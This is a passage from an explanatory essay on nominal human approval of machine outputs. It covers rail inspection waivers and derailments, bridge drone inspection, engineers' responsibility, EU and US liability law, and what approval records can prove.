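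People miss defects too. *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) describes a report that found that relying too much on visual inspections may have contributed to a commuter train derailment at Toronto's Union Station. A dip of an eighth of an inch over the limit is hard to see, especially when no train is pressing the track down.

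The union proposes inspecting more often by machine while keeping all the visual inspections. Congresswoman Dina Titus proposed similar legislation in May 2026. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require two visual inspections a week on main lines of class 3 or higher, along with regular machine measurement. Railways would have to act on a defect "immediately upon detection", which would end the delay while a finding waits for a reviewer but lead to more speed restrictions for false alarms.

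The amendment would also forbid waivers for any alternative inspection method that cannot detect every kind of defect listed in the rules. No existing sensor or human inspector could meet that standard. A better test would be whether the methods together check for each kind of defect at least as often as before. A railway would then have to say who will look for each kind of defect that its machines cannot detect, and when.

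### Five derailments near Altoona

The union says Norfolk Southern's main line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026. Trains had derailed nearby on 6 February and 7 March, and three more derailments followed on 11 August, 23 October and 1 December. The February derailment was the largest, with about 65 cars. In December, five cars derailed in the middle of the city. *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (Kibler, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and no hazardous material escaped, although one of the tank cars was carrying some.

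No investigation has blamed the waiver for the last three accidents. Norfolk Southern says that it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the machines there only as a supplement. If so, cancelled inspections cannot have contributed to these accidents, and the line will provide no evidence on whether cancelling inspections is safe. In its letter, the FRA warns that data from a railway that keeps all its visual inspections cannot be used to support reducing them.

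The causes are hard to establish from outside. WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026) reports that one of the first two derailments had a mechanical cause and the other a problem with the track. Norfolk Southern itself reported those causes to the FRA. WPSU added in a correction that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, was not investigating the August derailment, and that the FRA investigates only accidents that meet strict criteria, such as a death or serious injury.

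The public therefore depends on the railway to explain its own accidents. The explanation may still be true, but the railway has an interest in which cause it finds. Kibler (2026) reports in *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* that the local congressman, John Joyce, wrote to Norfolk Southern after the October derailment to ask why routine inspections had not identified whatever risk lay behind the accidents. His question concerns what the inspectors did not report, so no signed approval can answer it. The railway would have to produce its inspection plan and explain what each method could have found.

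### An inspector with 127 miles to cover

Keeping human inspectors on the track does not guarantee that they can inspect it properly. On 25 September 2021, Amtrak's Empire Builder derailed near Joplin, Montana, on track owned by BNSF Railway. Three passengers died and 49 people were injured. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports the NTSB's findings.

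The NTSB blamed the accident partly on worn rail and other track defects. A BNSF inspector had driven over the section twice that week and recorded concerns about it, but he did not get out to look more closely. The board said that a walking inspection would probably have identified the defects, and nobody had reported a walking inspection there for nearly a year. On his second trip, two days before the accident, the inspector worked for 16 hours and covered 127 miles of track. That allows about seven and a half minutes per mile, including breaks and any waits for trains to pass.

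The inspector's position resembles that of Roy, the loan officer with more files than she could read, although he was not approving a machine's finding. He formally inspected the track and was competent to recognise a defect, but investigators thought he probably lacked the time to stop. The case against him is somewhat stronger than the case against Roy, because he had noticed something at this place. But an inspector who stopped for ten minutes at every doubtful spot might not have finished the day's track.

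The NTSB called 127 miles "an excessive amount" and faulted BNSF for failing to manage its employees' workloads. It also criticised the FRA for setting no rules on workloads or on how worn a rail may become before a railway must replace it. The board had first called for wear limits after a derailment in Kentucky in 1980. Such limits would have required BNSF to replace the rail at Joplin whether or not the inspector stopped. Investigators thus treated the inspector's omission as one cause among several and asked who could have kept it from doing harm.

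Joplin also complicates the unions' case. The section had the two visual inspections the rules required that week, so a law preserving the number of inspections would have changed nothing, and that number matters less if the inspector cannot stop.

Machines could relieve inspectors if railways used the time saved for slower, closer inspections. Supporters of the waiver told the FRA that it would let railways send inspectors to places with higher risk. But Christie Lee, a BNSF track inspector, told the article's reporters that three inspectors used to cover about 70 miles of her territory and two now cover more than 90, which roughly doubles each inspector's share. She attributed the change to automated inspection. This is one inspector's account of one territory, but a regulator could easily check it by requiring railways to report miles per inspector along with the number of inspections.

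### A warning that understated the danger

A machine can also detect a problem but classify it as minor. The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 began with an overheated wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train. According to the NTSB's investigation, successive trackside detectors measured the bearing at 38, 103 and 253 degrees Fahrenheit above air temperature. The railway's rules required a crew to stop and inspect the train at a reading of 170 degrees, and to remove the car above 200.

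The 103-degree reading at Salem triggered a low-priority alert for railway staff at a monitoring desk, but no instruction for the crew to stop. The next detector, about 20 miles further on, sounded a critical alarm in the cab, but the train derailed as the crew were stopping it.

The NTSB found that the Salem alert did not reflect the bearing's true condition. Detectors of this type tend to report misleadingly low temperatures, and the board attributed the lack of adequate warning to this limitation and to Norfolk Southern's procedures. An analyst who studied the alert at once would have seen a reading 67 degrees below the level that required a stop. The bearing's 65-degree rise in the about 11 miles since the previous detector was more worrying. To act on that rise, an analyst would have needed time to compare readings and the authority to stop a train that the rules allowed to continue.

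The desk added a person but not much protection. The people who set the thresholds had largely decided how a bearing at 103 degrees would be handled before any train reached Salem, much as lenders decide most refusals when they set a cut-off, before an officer opens the file. Norfolk Southern says it has spent more than $2 billion on compensation and litigation since the derailment, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (2026).

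### Bridges, drones and the photographs nobody opens

Bridge inspection deals with unreported defects differently, because someone has to answer for the condition of the whole structure. The US National Bridge Inspection Standards require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge throughout a routine inspection. The team leader plans and carries out the inspection and reports the results. Some states also require a licensed engineer to seal the report.

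Drones and image analysis do not change who holds these duties. A drone can photograph the underside of a deck that an inspector would otherwise need a crane to reach, and software can mark possible cracks in the pictures. But for steel parts under tension whose failure could bring down the bridge, the standards require a "hands-on" inspection, within arm's length. A photograph can help the inspector decide where to look but cannot replace that inspection.

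The team leader also has to decide how far to trust the software about the rest of the bridge, where it found nothing. Suppose a drone takes 8,000 photographs and the software marks 200. A team leader who examines only those 200 and reports that the bridge is in good condition is also making a claim about the 7,800 she did not open. Her approval is nominal for most of the bridge, even if she studied every marked crack carefully.

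She could examine a random sample of the unmarked photographs. If she opens 300 and finds no missed crack, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unmarked photographs contain one, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049). But 1% of 7,800 is 78 photographs, and one of them could show a crack in an important place. A sensible plan would be to open every photograph of the most important parts and sample the rest. Railways could likewise send inspectors to randomly chosen stretches where the sensors had reported nothing.

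### Responsible charge

Engineers have an older rule about signing someone else's work. In American licensing law, an engineer who seals a document declares that he or she was in "responsible charge" of the work, which roughly means directly controlling and personally supervising it. The model rules for state licensing boards forbid engineers to seal work that is outside their competence or was not prepared under their responsible charge. States differ in the details, and some let an engineer adopt another person's work after a thorough review.

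The rule requires more than a substantive approval at the end. An engineer who planned the drone's flight, tested the software on known cracks and compared its results with the bridge has a good claim to have been in responsible charge. The claim is much weaker if the engineer received a finished report by email and read it carefully, even with ample time and entirely free to refuse. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, an endpoint action would usually not be enough, and the engineer's role would need to be closer to an involved interaction.

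The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed replacing the single long rods that hung both walkways from the ceiling with two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the ceiling and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections at the upper walkway. The engineering firm put its review stamp on the fabricator's drawings and returned them without calculating whether the connections could carry the load.

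Jack Gillum had sealed the project's structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer. They argued that, by custom, the fabricator was responsible for designing such connections. Missouri's licensing authorities revoked both men's licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The engineers kept the responsibility that came with the seal even if they delegated the work.

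The fabricator's proposal played the same part as a machine's would have. It arrived complete, it looked like a routine detail, and the approvers assumed that whoever produced it had done the calculation. Unlike the inspector at Joplin, Gillum and Duncan ran the review themselves, so the rule penalized people who could have arranged a proper check. If the rule were applied to a junior engineer whose employer demands 40 seals a day, it could produce a moral crumple zone. But the engineer would also have what Roy lacked, a legal reason to refuse that the employer could not easily dismiss, because sealing the work unread could end the engineer's career.

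Track inspection under the waiver has no equivalent of the seal. The qualified reviewer validates individual findings, but nobody signs for the track where the machines found nothing. A railway could ask a named engineer to declare each month that a whole line, including that track, is fit for its speed limit. To be in responsible charge of that declaration, the engineer would need a say in which sensors the railway uses, how often people walk the line, and how many miles each person must cover.

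## How the law divides liability among approver, deployer and maker

People hurt when a structure fails need to claim money from someone who is legally liable, because taking away an engineer's licence does not compensate them. When a person has approved a machine's proposal, they may be able to sue more than one party. The rules differ between countries, but most Western legal systems offer the same four routes to a claim.

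### Four routes to compensation

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Where a nominal approval moves liability |
|---|---|---|
| The approver's negligence | The approver took less care than the role demanded, and this caused the harm | Towards an approver who could have checked; away from one who could not |
| The employer's liability for its staff | An employee was negligent while doing the job | Nowhere, because the employer pays for the employee's negligence whatever form it took |
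| The deployer's own negligence | The deployer was careless in staffing, training or choosing the system | Towards the deployer, if its arrangements made the approval nominal |
| The maker's liability for a defective product | The product was defective and caused the harm; the maker need not have been careless | Usually nowhere |

The law is stricter than ordinary moral judgement about an approver who lacks competence. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), an inexperienced doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so a monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. He asked a senior registrar to check, and the registrar missed the mistake. The English Court of Appeal held that inexperience was no excuse, because the standard of care depends on the post, but that the junior doctor had met the standard by asking for help. It found the registrar negligent.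 The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the error had caused the baby's blindness. By this reasoning, a loan officer in her second week cannot use her inexperience as a defence, but she can protect herself by referring a doubtful file to someone senior.

An approver who lacked time has a better defence, since a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. That person might have complained or refused to sign, so a written protest like Roy's is valuable evidence.

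An employer is liable for its employees' negligence even if it was not careless itself. This rule generally does not apply if the approver is an independent contractor, as many American surgeons are. In theory, the employer can then recover the damages from the employee, as the House of Lords allowed in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had reversed carelessly. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims in ordinary cases, and German courts limit what employers can recover from careless staff.

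Criminal law doesn't shift liability from the approver to the deployer or maker in this way. After the crash in Arizona, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the driver a "liability sponge", which means much the same as "moral crumple zone".

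The deployer's own negligence is the route that fits a nominal approval best. Htin analyses it with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. More precisely, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution would have reduced the probability. Suppose a hospital could give its surgeons enough time to study cutting plans for 60,000 a year, and this would cut the annual chance of a 500,000 injury from 20% to 5%. The precaution is worth 0.15 × 500,000 = 75,000 a year, so the hospital is negligent if it does without. If the chance would fall only to 10%, the precaution is worth 50,000 and the formula excuses the hospital. Courts rarely have such figures, although a deployer that plants errors among its machine's proposals would have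 some of them.

### Does a signature release the maker?

A maker may argue that an independent human decision came between its product and the harm. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause. The cases below concern a chart, a chisel and a drug, and in each one a person's conduct came between the product and the injury.

In 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines aircraft crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The approach chart, published by Jeppesen, contained two drawings that seemed to have the same scale, though one covered three miles and the other fifteen. The printed figures were correct, so a pilot who read them carefully could have avoided the confusion. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a US federal appeals court still upheld the finding that the chart was defective, because its purpose was to let pilots grasp the figures at a glance. A surgical planning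 screen that makes an oversized implant look right would be open to the same criticism, even if it also displayed the correct measurements.

*Taylor v Rover* (1966) reached the opposite result. A badly hardened chisel splintered and injured an English car worker. A supervisor knew the chisel had splintered before but had left it in use. The court held that the employer's decision to keep using it had broken the causal link between the manufacturer and the injury.

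The crew in the chart case could have discovered the danger, whereas Rover's supervisor knew of it. If courts apply that distinction to machine proposals, an approver's signature alone will not release the maker from liability. The maker will have a much better defence if the inspector saw that a crack was too deep for a seven-day repair and signed anyway than if the inspector signed without looking.

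A maker may avoid liability for an inadequate warning if the injured person cannot show that a better one would have changed the approver's decision. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned doctors more clearly about a risk of suicide with the antidepressant Zoloft. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim because her husband's doctor had not read Pfizer's information about the drug, and she could not show that a better warning would have changed his decision. Similarly, a maker that left an alert off a surgical planning screen could avoid liability if the surgeon never read the alerts. This defence does not help a maker whose design was defective, and the injured person might argue that the warning should have blocked the next step until the surgeon dealt with it.

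### Dividing a loss of 500,000

If several parties are liable, a court may have to divide the loss. Suppose a patient loses 500,000 and the court assigns 30% (150,000) to the surgeon who approved the plan, 20% (100,000) to the hospital and 50% (250,000) to the maker.

Under separate liability, each party owes the patient only its own share. Under joint liability (short for "joint and several liability"), the patient can demand all 500,000 from any one party, which can then claim contributions from the others. The table shows what each party finally pays, in thousands. It assumes that the solvent parties divide an insolvent party's share in proportion to their own shares, and that an employer does not seek repayment from its employee.

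| Situation | Surgeon | Hospital | Maker | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability, all solvent | 150 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Joint liability, all solvent | 150 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Separate liability, maker insolvent | 150 | 100 | 0 | 250 |
| Joint liability, maker insolvent | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| Hospital employs the surgeon, all solvent, either rule | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
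| Hospital employs the surgeon, separate liability, maker insolvent | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Hospital employs the surgeon, joint liability, maker insolvent | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The choice between separate and joint liability matters only when a defendant cannot pay. Under joint liability, the other defendants must then cover the unpaid share, which the patient would lose under separate liability. That seems fair to a hospital that chose to buy from a financially weak start-up, but it is harsher on an independent surgeon, whose bill doubles because of a company she may have had no part in choosing. Many American states have restricted joint liability for reasons like this.

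Now suppose the surgeon proves that the hospital gave her two minutes per plan, and the court reduces her share to 5% and raises the hospital's to 45%. If she is independent and everyone is solvent, she saves 125,000. If the hospital employs her, it pays both shares, 250,000 in total, either way. For employed approvers, therefore, whether the approval was nominal or substantive may not affect who pays damages. It still matters for their careers and for any prosecution. It also matters for prevention, because a deployer that can treat the loss as one employee's lapse has less reason to change the conditions that produced it.

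### The new Product Liability Directive

New EU rules make claims against makers easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December. Read literally, that would have left products launched that day under neither directive, since the old one covers only earlier products. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrects the date.

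A surgical robot already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which will operate alongside the new EU directive for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each country must also pass its own law to implement the directive. Italy did so in November 2026, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

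The Council of the EU's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Britain may do the same. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal of 8 October 2026 to bring software and AI under the UK's strict liability rules. The consultation runs until January 2027.

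A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble says includes the behaviour of a machine user who loses concentration. A maker of planning software will therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a surgeon skimming the hundredth plan. If the product is defective, carelessness by someone else, such as the surgeon, does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient. Carelessness by the injured person can reduce it, so an inspector who confirms a faulty reading without looking at it and is then hurt by the defect could lose part of his compensation.

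The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover pure financial loss or discrimination, so a person wrongly refused a loan must rely on other law, such as the data protection rules in the SCHUFA case. After a derailment, injured passengers can claim under the directive, but the railway cannot claim for its wrecked wagons. Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026) notes that injured workers can claim too.

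For inspection, the most useful provision may be the one that requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to fulfil that purpose. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and software that searches for cracks has a similar purpose. A passenger could therefore bring a claim over a crack the software missed, even though no one had approved anything. The passenger would still have to show that the public could expect the software to find that kind of crack.

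### Proving a defect from the outside

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That can be impossible for someone who has no access to the machine. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the surgical team had to continue without it. The patient later suffered complications and sued the maker. He lost because he had no expert witness to show that the robot was defective and had caused the complications.

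Under the new directive, an EU patient who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

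A further presumption helps when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the case even with the maker's documents. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Suppose experts put the chance that a registration fault injured a patient's knee at 60%. A court that normally requires a high degree of certainty would reject the claim, but under this rule it could presume that the fault caused the injury unless the maker disproved it.

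The maker can rebut every presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. But it generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if software or a missing safety update within its control caused it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

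These aids to proof apply only to claims against makers and others in the supply chain. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the formal notice followed on 6 October. The official reason, reported in EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree.

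An injured patient may therefore find it easier to sue a robot's maker than the hospital that allowed two minutes to review each plan, even if the hospital was more to blame. The directive's rules on joint liability don't change this, because they cover only parties liable under the directive. National law determines whether the hospital and the maker are jointly liable.

Italy has filled part of the gap with a national decree. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree, in force since 30 September 2026, lets courts order the disclosure of system logs and information on human oversight in any claim for damage caused by the use of AI. If the damage results from a breach of the EU's AI Act, the court presumes the causal link. This presumption will have limited effect at first, because the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The decree also makes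 it a crime for a professional deployer of a high-risk system to intentionally omit the required human oversight, if this endangers life or safety.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation.

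### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

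Together the two articles cover most of the conditions of a substantive approval. Neither explicitly mentions time, though "support" could include it, and neither protects an approver from penalties for disagreeing. They impose no duty on the approver personally. When a hospital gives a surgeon no usable way to reject a plan, responsibility under the articles falls on the hospital and the maker, which should help the surgeon in a negligence case.

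The EU has postponed both sets of duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq lists the new dates.

| Sector | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Yes, if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit | Yes, if the AI assesses the creditworthiness of individuals; fraud detection and loans to companies fall outside | 2 December 2027 |
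| Roads and utilities | Yes, if the AI is a safety component in their operation | 2 December 2027 |
| Railways | Not directly | No fixed date |

The Act's list of critical infrastructure omits railways. For rail equipment, as for some other products, the Act leaves the details to later sector rules, which must take its requirements into account. Bridges are also a doubtful case, because software that closes a road when it detects dangerous movement is plainly a safety component, but software that sorts photographs for an inspector may not be.

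Before the new dates, an injured person cannot rely on a breach of these duties. A court could still treat the duties as evidence of what a careful deployer would do, particularly if the deployer knew about automation bias and had time to prepare.

### Contracts and instructions for use

Makers often try to place the duty to verify on the approver. The instructions may require the surgeon to check every landmark, the licence may describe the software as "decision support only", and an indemnity clause may oblige the hospital to reimburse the maker for patients' claims. Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives the instructions more force, because a deployer that ignores them breaches the Act.

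A specific instruction that people can follow deserves weight. If the manual tells the surgeon to touch a known landmark before the robot starts milling, and the surgeon skips this ten-second check, a court is likely to find the surgeon negligent. It may also conclude that the robot was safe when used as directed. An instruction to "verify all outputs" deserves little weight, for the same reason that a vague warning does.

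Courts have also stopped makers from leaving an essential safeguard to the customer. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), a punch press sold without a guard crushed the hand of an 18-year-old worker. The maker relied on a trade custom that buyers fitted their own guards. New Jersey's highest court held that the maker could not rely on that custom if it could feasibly have fitted a safety device itself. The preamble to the EU directive similarly states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

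A maker may have to warn the deployer as well as the approver. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it. The hospital needs the warning because it, not the surgeon, decides which surgeons may use the robot and what training they need.

Whether a court enforces a liability clause depends largely on who would bear the loss. Two English appeal decisions from the 1980s concerned the same standard clause, which made anyone hiring an excavator with its driver responsible for the driver's negligence. In *Phillips v Hyland*, the driver damaged the hirer's own building. The court found the clause unreasonable and made the excavator's owner pay. In *Thompson v Lohan*, the driver's negligence killed a man, and his widow had already obtained compensation from the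 owner. The court let the owner use the clause to recover the money from the hirer.

An indemnity between a hospital and a maker would resemble the clause in *Thompson*, because it determines which company finally pays without reducing what the patient receives. Similarly, under the EU directive, a maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves who pays. An indemnity can therefore undo much of a court's division of the loss. In the earlier example, a hospital that had agreed to cover the maker's 250,000 would pay that half of the damages on top of its own share.

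### Judging oversight by what the approver could do

Htin proposes that courts should ask whether a person could actually oversee the system, not just whether one was present. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee the system without designing the work around human abilities. It might have to have approvers record their own reasoning before seeing a score, show them when a case is unlike those the model was trained on, and train them on the system's failures. A maker would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

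In places, the law is already moving toward basing liability on actual control. Italy's enabling statute required the government to consider a person's actual level of control when setting rules on criminal liability, according to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026). Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that liability in military teams of people and machines should depend on how the two interact in practice. Under such a test, Hale would remain liable for the files she could have read, while most of the liability for Dunn's and Roy's refusals would move to their lenders.

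Htin's reliance on recognised standards is the weaker part of the proposal. A maker could document every step of a risk-management procedure and still sell software with a misleading screen. Liability under the EU directive does not depend on carelessness, so a maker would have to disprove the defect or the causal link to rebut the directive's presumption. Htin, who compares this presumption with the proposed one, suggests instead that makers could rebut it by proving that they followed safety standards.

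The proposal also faces an objection that Htin partly anticipates. Some systems detect patterns that no clinician can see, so the burden of checking them is effectively infinite, and nobody is negligent under Hand's formula for failing to check. A hospital could escape liability by buying a system too opaque for anyone to oversee, while a competitor with a clearer system would face claims whenever its staff missed something.

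Checking each result is only one possible precaution. The hospital could also test the system before using it, limit it to certain patients or decide not to buy it. The burden of these precautions is finite, so a court can ask whether the hospital was careless to rely on a system whose results its staff could not check.

That reply does not help every patient. Suppose a tool finds 40 tumours a year that doctors would have missed and leads to two unnecessary operations. The hospital tested it properly, and giving it up would do more harm than good, so using it is not negligent. If the tool is also as accurate as the public can expect, it is not defective, and the two patients have no claim by any of the four routes. New Zealand pays for many injuries from medical treatment through a public scheme that does not require proof of fault. Such a scheme could compensate both patients, but the hospital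 would need another reason to keep testing the tool.

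## What the record of an approval can prove

Disputes about liability often depend on details of the approval, such as whether the surgeon had time to study the plan or whether the inspector opened the signal trace. The people involved may have forgotten these details by the time anyone asks, so the record may be the best evidence left. A record can show that someone approved, what they saw and why they agreed, but many records show only that someone approved.

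### Two entries for one refusal

Suppose the fisherman whose winter income caused the model's error disputes the refusal a year later. In one version of this invented case, the lender's log contains only "Refusal approved, J. Marsh, 12 March, 10:42". In another, it contains the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver and time | J. Marsh, 12 March, 10:42 |
| Proposal | Refuse: score 512, cut-off 540, model version 4.2 |
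| Evidence available | Score, main reasons, three months of bank statements, last year's tax return |
| Evidence opened | Score, main reasons, bank statements |
| Options offered | Refuse, grant, refer to a colleague |
| Time with the file open | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| Reason entered | "Monthly income too low for the repayments" |

A court could infer from the short entry that someone using Marsh's account confirmed the refusal at 10:42. If officers share passwords, the court could not be sure it was Marsh. The entry would look the same for Hale, who opened no files, for Dunn, whose disagreement had no effect, and for Roy, who had too many files to read. Short entries are more useful in bulk, since an auditor who finds 400 approvals under one name in an hour can calculate that they took nine seconds each on average.

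The detailed entry shows that Marsh had the file open for almost as long as a proper check takes, but did not open the tax return, which would have shown what the fisherman earned in summer. It also records the model version, so an expert can find out how the model treated three winter months. A fuller record can therefore count against the approver. Marsh would have to explain why the bank statements seemed sufficient, and the lender could show that it had supplied the evidence.

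It still leaves room for doubt. Marsh may have opened the statements without reading them. The list of options shows that the screen had a "grant" button, but not that the button worked or that officers could use it without penalty. The reason is the weakest evidence, because Marsh could have copied it from the model's own list. It would be more convincing if Marsh had entered it before seeing the score or had included a fact the model had not used.

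### What organisations must keep

The first three rows below describe US federal rules. The hospital rules apply to hospitals that take part in Medicare. The last row describes the EU's AI Act.

| Record | Required contents | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's operative report | Techniques, findings, tissue removed or altered, and the surgeon's signature | Five years |
| Lender's file on a consumer application | The application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice and reasons sent to the applicant | 25 months after the notice |
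| Track inspection record | Date, place, any defect, what the inspector did about it, and the inspector's signature | One year |
| Log of a high-risk AI system | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Six months |

The rule on operative reports does not mention the plan a robot proposed, the changes the surgeon made or the robot's own log. A track inspection record has to list defects, so it can omit a dip that is just within the limit. A lender must keep the information it used, but the rule does not require a record of which parts the officer opened. A lender that knows of no dispute may also lawfully discard the file before the applicant's time to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally five years, runs out.

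Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for makers. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

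These duties will begin on the same postponed dates as the Act's other high-risk duties, and they do not apply directly to rail equipment either. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles apply directly to AI in that group of products, and that Article 12 is not one of them.

Six months is shorter than the time an injured person has to sue under the new Product Liability Directive, which is generally three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that kept a robot's log for only six months could have deleted it before the patient knew anything was wrong. The patient could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of a system that shapes a knee, but winning that argument would not recover the log.

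Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that recognises faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. A credit-scoring log could apparently comply with the article without naming the officer who signed.

None of these rules expressly requires a record of how long the approver spent, what they opened, how many other cases they had that day, or what consequences they would have faced for refusing. Italian courts can now order the disclosure of information on human oversight, but a lender cannot disclose information it never recorded. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says deployers need to document the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and where problems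 are escalated. It warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The documents it recommends would prove that the deployer had arranged a review, but not that anyone carried it out on a particular case.

### Batches, updates and snapshots

When a reviewer approves many cases at once, the record can prove much less about each one. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes reviewers at American health insurers who concentrate on complex recommendations, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a time. The article came from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and offers no measurements.

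Suppose an officer at a lender studies ten refusals closely, leaves 190 unopened and approves all 200 with one click. The log then holds 200 identical entries, and the lender can tell every applicant that a person approved the refusal. If the system marked the 190 as "approved in a batch, not opened", the lender could no longer present them as reviewed. Knight reports that an Arizona law in effect since July 2026 goes further for health insurance, requiring a medical director to review individually each denial based on medical necessity.

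Later changes to the model cause a different problem. Suppose the lender updates its model in June to handle seasonal income better, and the fisherman complains in September. The new version gives him 548 points, above the cut-off. An investigator who reopens the file sees a proposal to grant the loan and may conclude that Marsh overruled it. The fisherman's data may also have changed, if he has paid off a debt or a credit agency has deleted a mistaken entry. According to Knight, most health plans can show that someone looked at a disputed decision and cite current grounds for it, but far fewer can produce the data and rules that applied at the time.

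A snapshot prevents this by preserving the case as it stood at approval, including the input data, model version, cut-off, screen and available options. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) proposes a similar list for AI systems that work with geographical data, and adds the parameters, the policies in force, any failures and the human decisions. The design is untested, but storage costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. At one megabyte per case, 1,000 cases a day for 250 days would need 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

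The lender also needs to keep the old model in working order. The saved score records what Marsh saw, but finding out what the score would have been with a full year's income requires running the model again. To prove that nobody has altered a snapshot, the lender could send a cryptographic fingerprint of it to an outside body on the same day, because any later change would produce a different fingerprint.

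Even a perfect copy of the screen shows only what reached the approver, not the warnings that were lost earlier. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* adds that dissent can be lost in the same way. To prove that the surgeon never saw the scanner's warning about image quality, the hospital would have to keep the scanner's file as well as the copy of the screen.

### A flight recorder for robots

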